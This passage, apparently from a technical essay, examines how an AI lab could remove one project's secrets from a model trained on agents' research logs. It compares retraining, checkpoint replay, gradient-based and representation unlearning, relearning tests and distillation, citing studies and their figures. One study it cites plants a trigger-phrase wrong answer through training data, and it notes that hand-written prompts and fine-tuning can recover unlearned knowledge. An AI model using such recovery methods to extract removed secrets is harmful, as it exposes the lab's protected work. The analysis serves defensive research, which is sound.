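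Separation seems to have caused almost no such loss in this experiment. On subjects that were switched on, GRAM scored 0.97 and the filtered models 0.82. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM benefited from training on all four specialist subjects, but the LoRA adapters scored 0.98, and each learned from only one specialist subject. Most of GRAM's advantage over the filtered models therefore probably has another cause, such as how often the model saw the specialist text.

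That result favors adapters, but training on virology would help a model little with Lisp. ALPINE and SUMMIT are both about how to train models, so a model trained for one could gain much more from the other's logs. The experiments also scored text prediction, while the other studies measured document completion, short factual answers, database queries and office questions. None of them had an agent plan an experiment, run it and decide what to try next, and no published study appears to have measured what research agents lose when a lab trains them on separate projects.

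A lab could use its own logs to compare separate adapters with a merged model. It would train the merged model on all projects' logs, on isolated machines. It would also train one set of separate adapters, and a second set on top of a shared adapter that had learned only from checked general lessons. All three setups would start from the same base model and use the same amount of compute. The lab would then count how many research tasks each completed from each compartment, including some that depend on methods another team discovered. It should also include tasks from a new project whose secrets appear in none of the logs, to distinguish research skill from knowledge of other teams' secrets. If the merged model did better only on tasks that another team had already solved, its advantage would come largely from the secrets that the compartments are meant to protect.

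## Removing a project's secrets after training

A lab may need to remove secrets from a model it has already trained. Someone may have saved ALPINE's transcripts under the wrong tag, or the recipe may have become more sensitive since the lab trained on it. The lab may also want to give all 600 staff a merged model that it built for ten senior people. Each case requires unlearning, which means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

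If ALPINE has its own adapter, the lab can delete or retrain it. With a merged model, the lab has to remove ALPINE's influence from weights that also hold the work of 39 other compartments.

### Retraining without the data

The most reliable method is to retrain the model without ALPINE's transcripts. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition of unlearning on this method. Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce many different models, and unlearning is exact if it produces models with the same probability distribution as training that never included the removed data. Differential privacy doesn't meet this standard because it makes each record's influence small but not zero.

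To avoid retraining everything, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that a record affects only one model. The models' answers are combined by majority vote or a similar rule. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the model before each new slice. To remove a record, the developer returns to the model saved before that record's slice and retrains only that model from there, without the record.

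With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on one simple task and 2.45 times as fast on another, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced such losses to about 2 points.

If the invented lab split its logs at random into 20 shards, each shard would contain about 15 of the 300 transcripts with ALPINE's recipe, so the lab would have to retrain all 20 models. Sharding by compartment would confine most of the retraining to one model. But a vote among 40 separately trained models can't combine ALPINE's schedule with SUMMIT's finding, so the lab would lose much of the benefit of merging.

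### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A lab that trains continually can use its saved monthly models like SISA's slices. Suppose the lab updates its model at the end of every month, ALPINE's logs first entered the training data in month 3, and the lab decides to remove them in month 12. The last clean checkpoint is from the end of month 2, so the lab has to repeat the ten updates for months 3 to 12. In general, removing data first used in month *k* takes 13 − *k* updates, or 6.5 on average if every month is equally likely.

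*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) showed that a developer can make such a replay exact down to the last bit. During the original training, the system records which examples went into each small batch, along with the random seed and the learning rate. The replay substitutes a blank example with zero weight for each removed one. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every weight in the replayed model matched a separate run of the same procedure. The developer must have kept these records and a clean checkpoint from the start. The experiments also used a single processor, whereas a large lab trains on thousands.

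The replay was exact but not cheap. Removing a random 5 per cent of the examples took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training, because some of them appeared almost at the beginning. If *m* affected examples are scattered at random over one pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

*m* / (*m* + 1).

That is 80 per cent for the 4 transcripts with SUMMIT's finding and 99.7 per cent for ALPINE's 300. Going back therefore saves a lot only when the secret first appeared late in training.

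Reinforcement learning complicates the replay because a model rebuilt without ALPINE's logs would make different attempts at each task. The lab would have to run that stage again and repeat its safety tests on the new model.

### Changing the weights directly

Approximate unlearning avoids the replay by editing the current weights. The lab prepares a removal set of text about the secret and a retain set that represents what the model should still know.

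One family of methods runs ordinary training in reverse. At each step, the lab computes the model's loss on a few passages from both sets, then adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the removal passages and keep it low on the others. In the version called gradient difference, training minimises

L = −L(removal) + α L(retain),

where α sets how strongly the lab protects other knowledge. The lab stops once the model gives "70 per cent" little probability after "the learning rate drops at".

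Nothing in this formula limits the removal term, so a long run can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as the model forgets. If a passage had probability *p*₀ before unlearning and now has probability *p*, the strength of the push is

2 / (1 + (*p*₀/*p*)^β).

This starts at 1 and, with β at 0.1, falls to 0.40 when the passage has become a million times less likely.

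Another family disrupts the model's internal representations. In representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, the lab picks a layer and a random direction *u*. It then trains the model so that removal passages produce activations near a meaningless point, *cu*, while retain passages produce the same activations as before:

L = Σ ‖*h* − *cu*‖² (removal) + α Σ ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² (retain).

Here *h* is the current activation, *h*₀ is the original activation, and *c* is a fixed scale. Later layers then receive noise when the text concerns ALPINE's recipe. Learning rates come up in most text about training, so the noise may also spoil answers the lab wants to keep.

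The result of unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned things. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then unlearned the same dataset from each. Unlearning was usually slowest when that dataset had come last. For a lab that updates its model monthly, the newest secrets may therefore be the hardest to unlearn this way, although they are the easiest to remove by going back to a checkpoint.

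Yu and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear model, that reversed training on the removal set alone cannot match retraining for every order of the data. The proof does not cover methods that also use a retain set, as most practical methods do.

### What should count as success

A model that no longer recites a customer's address has arguably forgotten it, but a rival can use a research secret in any form. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that covers every form:

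*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0.

θ stands for the trained weights, *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning, *Y* for the true value of the secret, and *I* for the information that one gives about the other. Applied to ALPINE, it means that the final weights would be no different, apart from chance, if the learning rate had dropped at 60 per cent instead of 70. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so a lab has to test samples.

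| What to test | Example for ALPINE's recipe |
|---|---|
| The statement | When should the learning rate drop? |
| Paraphrases and conversions | At which step should it drop in a run of 120,000 steps? |
| Behaviour | Does the model write 0.70 into a new training script? |
| Consequences | When will the lab introduce SUMMIT's science text? |
| Inferences | Can the model work out the schedule from learning rates printed in other teams' logs? |

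A model can retain paraphrases even after it unlearns the original wording. In a small experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a model two phrasings of the same kind of answer, then unlearned one of them. With four of the six training orders, only the targeted phrasing became less likely; with the other two, both did.

A model may also be able to work out a removed secret from its consequences. Suppose the model has lost the recipe but still knows that the science text comes in after 14 trillion of 20 trillion tokens, and that it works best just after the learning rate drops. The model can divide 14 by 20 to find that the text comes in 70 per cent of the way through training. The removal set therefore has to include such consequences as well as the recipe, so somebody must first think of them. To tell a lucky guess from a failed removal, the lab again needs a control model that never saw the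 recipe.

### What relearning tests have found

A relearning test looks for knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its answers. Researchers briefly retrain the model and check whether the removed facts return. The retraining must not teach the model the facts being tested, so Deeb and Roger used facts that can't be inferred from one another. They split the facts into five parts of 157 each and applied unlearning to all of them in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth.

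Gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers all lowered accuracy on the facts they were meant to remove. But for facts from the model's original training, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had only been hidden.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35 per cent for the gradient-difference and wrong-answer methods, but still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31 per cent, so the first two methods had removed nearly everything. In tests on models that process images as well as text, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) likewise found that unlearning removes fine-tuned knowledge much faster than knowledge from the original training.

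This is somewhat encouraging for a lab whose secrets enter through fine-tuning. But an invented birthday has no connection to anything else, while ALPINE's recipe appears in scripts, explanations and results, and agents keep using it. After ten months of continual training, the recipe may behave more like original knowledge. Deeb and Roger also showed that a fine-tuned fact can stay hidden in a model after unlearning. They stored birthdays in one half of a model's layers and unlearned them only in the other half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83.

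Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, explained why good behaviour is such weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. They trained a model that knew English and Korean to give the same outputs as a model that had never seen Korean. The two then behaved almost identically, but the one that had known Korean relearned it much faster. A new model with random weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it, so the hidden knowledge had not been copied along with the behaviour.

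The researchers turned this into a method called UNDO. The lab unlearns the secret in the ordinary way, damages a copy of the resulting model, and trains the copy to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where θ is the unlearned model, *N* is random noise and β sets the noise's size. A larger α destroys more of the old weights and takes more computing power to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power.

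Those results come from small models trained for the experiment. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, UNDO still slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 per cent, and other methods struck a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data to repair the model.

For the invented lab, UNDO would probably take far more compute than going back to a checkpoint. If the original training used 20 trillion tokens, 60 per cent of that is 12 trillion, while ten monthly updates contain only 8.3 billion tokens of logs. UNDO makes more sense if the lab has no clean checkpoint or already plans to distil the model into a smaller one. Even then, the lab should test the result with canaries, because UNDO trains on the teacher's probabilities, which can carry hidden content.

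The strongest results of 2026 come from changing what unlearning does inside the model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's activations. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of the change. Their analysis gives the share reversed after *T* steps as roughly

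1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*),

where σ² is the variation along a direction and *c* a constant. If *c*σ² is 0.1, relearning reverses 99 per cent of the change in 50 steps. Along a direction with a thousandth of the variation, it reverses only 0.5 per cent.

The new method therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the unlearning loss. Xiao and colleagues repeated Deeb and Roger's test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where random guessing would get about 25% right.

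| Subject removed | Original model | RMU, before and after relearning | Best combination with the new method, before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Dangerous biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Dates of historical events | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The new method removed cybersecurity knowledge with little loss of other knowledge. The model scored 64.7 on a general test afterward, compared with 65.1 originally and 52.8 after RMU. The method also helped on two other models of similar size. Xiao and colleagues did not test it against carefully worded prompts or weight compression, either of which may revive hidden knowledge.

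Two other groups report comparable progress. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three rounds of relearning raised the accuracy of a model treated with ordinary NPO on dangerous biology from 26 to 51 per cent, while a model with added protection stayed at 26 per cent. Relearning from 60 examples raised the ordinary model to 63 per cent and the protected one to 36. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used a different rule for updating the weights. When the researchers retrained its best version on a tenth of the removal set, it stayed close to a model trained only on the retained data.

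It is less clear why some methods last. *Spectral Unlearning* suggests that moving the model's representations further makes the change harder to undo. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that the choice of which weights to change matters more than how far they move, which is closer to Xiao's explanation. A lab can't yet rely on either explanation instead of testing whether the removal lasts.

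Continual training creates a further risk because next month's update is more fine-tuning, and Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that even unrelated fine-tuning can undo unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), small changes to the weights can reverse unlearning done with ordinary NPO. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) presents a method meant to keep knowledge suppressed during later fine-tuning while the model still learns new tasks.

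The lab would have to repeat its relearning test after every update. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) proposes a score, based on a model's internal activations, that predicts whether knowledge will stay removed. The score could reduce the work of monthly checks, but the lab would still need to run a full test before giving the model to more people.

### The removal set is another copy of the secret

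To make the merged model unlearn ALPINE's recipe, somebody has to collect passages that state it, add paraphrases and implications of the recipe, and write test questions with correct answers. These materials form a short, well-organised guide to the secret, much more convenient for a thief than 5,000 transcripts. The person running the job also needs access to both ALPINE's files and the merged model's weights.

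Going back to a checkpoint exposes less of the secret. If the lab removes the whole compartment, it can select the transcripts by tag, and Abdullah X's replay needs only their identifiers, not their text. If the lab removes just the recipe, or has lost the tags, someone must first search the logs for the secret.

A good relearning test is also hard to build for one project. Deeb and Roger needed 785 unrelated facts, but ALPINE has perhaps 100 secrets, many of them connected. An agent retrained on the recipe for a small model might work out the recipe for a large one, so a correct answer would not prove that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. Splitting the 100 secrets in the same proportions as Deeb and Roger's facts would leave 20 for the final test, which gives a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points either way.

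ALPINE's own staff could prepare the set and run the job on isolated machines, then release only the score. They would also have to destroy the retrained model, because it can output the secrets if the test recovers them. The lab could develop its method on canaries, which it can share freely, but isolated canaries are likely to be easier to remove than a recipe that agents use every day.

### Following the secret through later models

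Removing a secret from one model does little if other models still contain it. In the example with monthly updates, every version since month 3 was trained on ALPINE's logs. If the lab also made three smaller models from each of those ten versions, it has 40 sets of weights to delete or correct, not counting backups.

Agents running on those versions wrote logs too. If 1 per cent of the other compartments' transcripts contain ALPINE's schedule, as in the earlier example, the logs from months 4 to 12 hold about 1,460 copies. A lab that returned to the month 2 checkpoint and replayed everything except ALPINE's own logs would train the clean model on all of those copies. The replay would fully remove the influence of the transcripts the lab left out, but the model would probably learn the schedule again from the others.

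Ding, Huang and Wang measured a similar return in *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation* (2026). In their simulation, a large model on a server and smaller models on 50 devices repeatedly trained on each other's outputs. Some of the data had taught the models a wrong answer to questions containing a certain trigger phrase. When the researchers corrected only the large model, its error rate on those questions rose again by up to 24 percentage points within ten rounds, averaged over five runs.

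Whether the secret fades or spreads depends on how often models copy it. As a simplified case, suppose all models are alike, and in each round every model keeps a share λ of the unwanted effect and picks up an extra share *g* from the others' outputs. The effect is multiplied by λ(1 + *g*) each round. If λ is 0.8 and *g* is 0.1, the factor is 0.88 and the effect dies out. If *g* rises to 0.3, the factor is 1.04 and even a small remainder grows.

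Ding and colleagues recorded every transfer between models and used the record to decide which ones to correct. They also blocked later outputs that contained the removed material. On average they corrected 12 of the 52 places where the wrong answer could survive, and the rise shrank to 5 points. They used records because questioning every model about the removed data would have sent that data to every device. An AI lab that tested all its models for ALPINE's recipe would face the same problem.

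The lab therefore needs to record which logs trained each model and which model wrote each log, starting before anything goes wrong. It could then retrain from the last clean checkpoint, leaving out ALPINE's transcripts and any later ones that might repeat the recipe. If it can't tell which later transcripts are safe, it has to either rely on filters, which miss some material, or drop nine months of agents' work.

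### Who the removal has to stop

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the right level of protection depends on the insight and the adversary, and the same applies to unlearning. Approximate methods are enough to stop a model from casually telling a SUMMIT employee about ALPINE's schedule, because she sees only the model's answers and has no particular interest in the recipe, and the lab can record what she asks. The lab should still test paraphrases and new scripts, since the model could give her the figure without her asking for it.

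Unlearning methods offer less protection against an employee who wants the secret. Deeb and Roger note that other researchers had extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge from an RMU model with hand-written prompts. Many of the lab's staff may also be allowed to fine-tune the model for their own projects, and could restore the secret by accident. The lab would have to withhold fine-tuning access or make sure the model passes a relearning test at least as strong as any fine-tuning its staff could do.

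Approximate unlearning is not adequate protection against someone who holds the weights. A thief can examine the model's internals and retrain it for as long as they like, while the 2026 tests used limited retraining on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Distillation into fresh weights is a stronger defence, but the evidence for it comes mainly from small models. For a secret that a state would try to steal, the lab should rebuild the model from a clean checkpoint with clean logs and destroy every later copy of the old model. None of these measures affects a copy that somebody has already taken.
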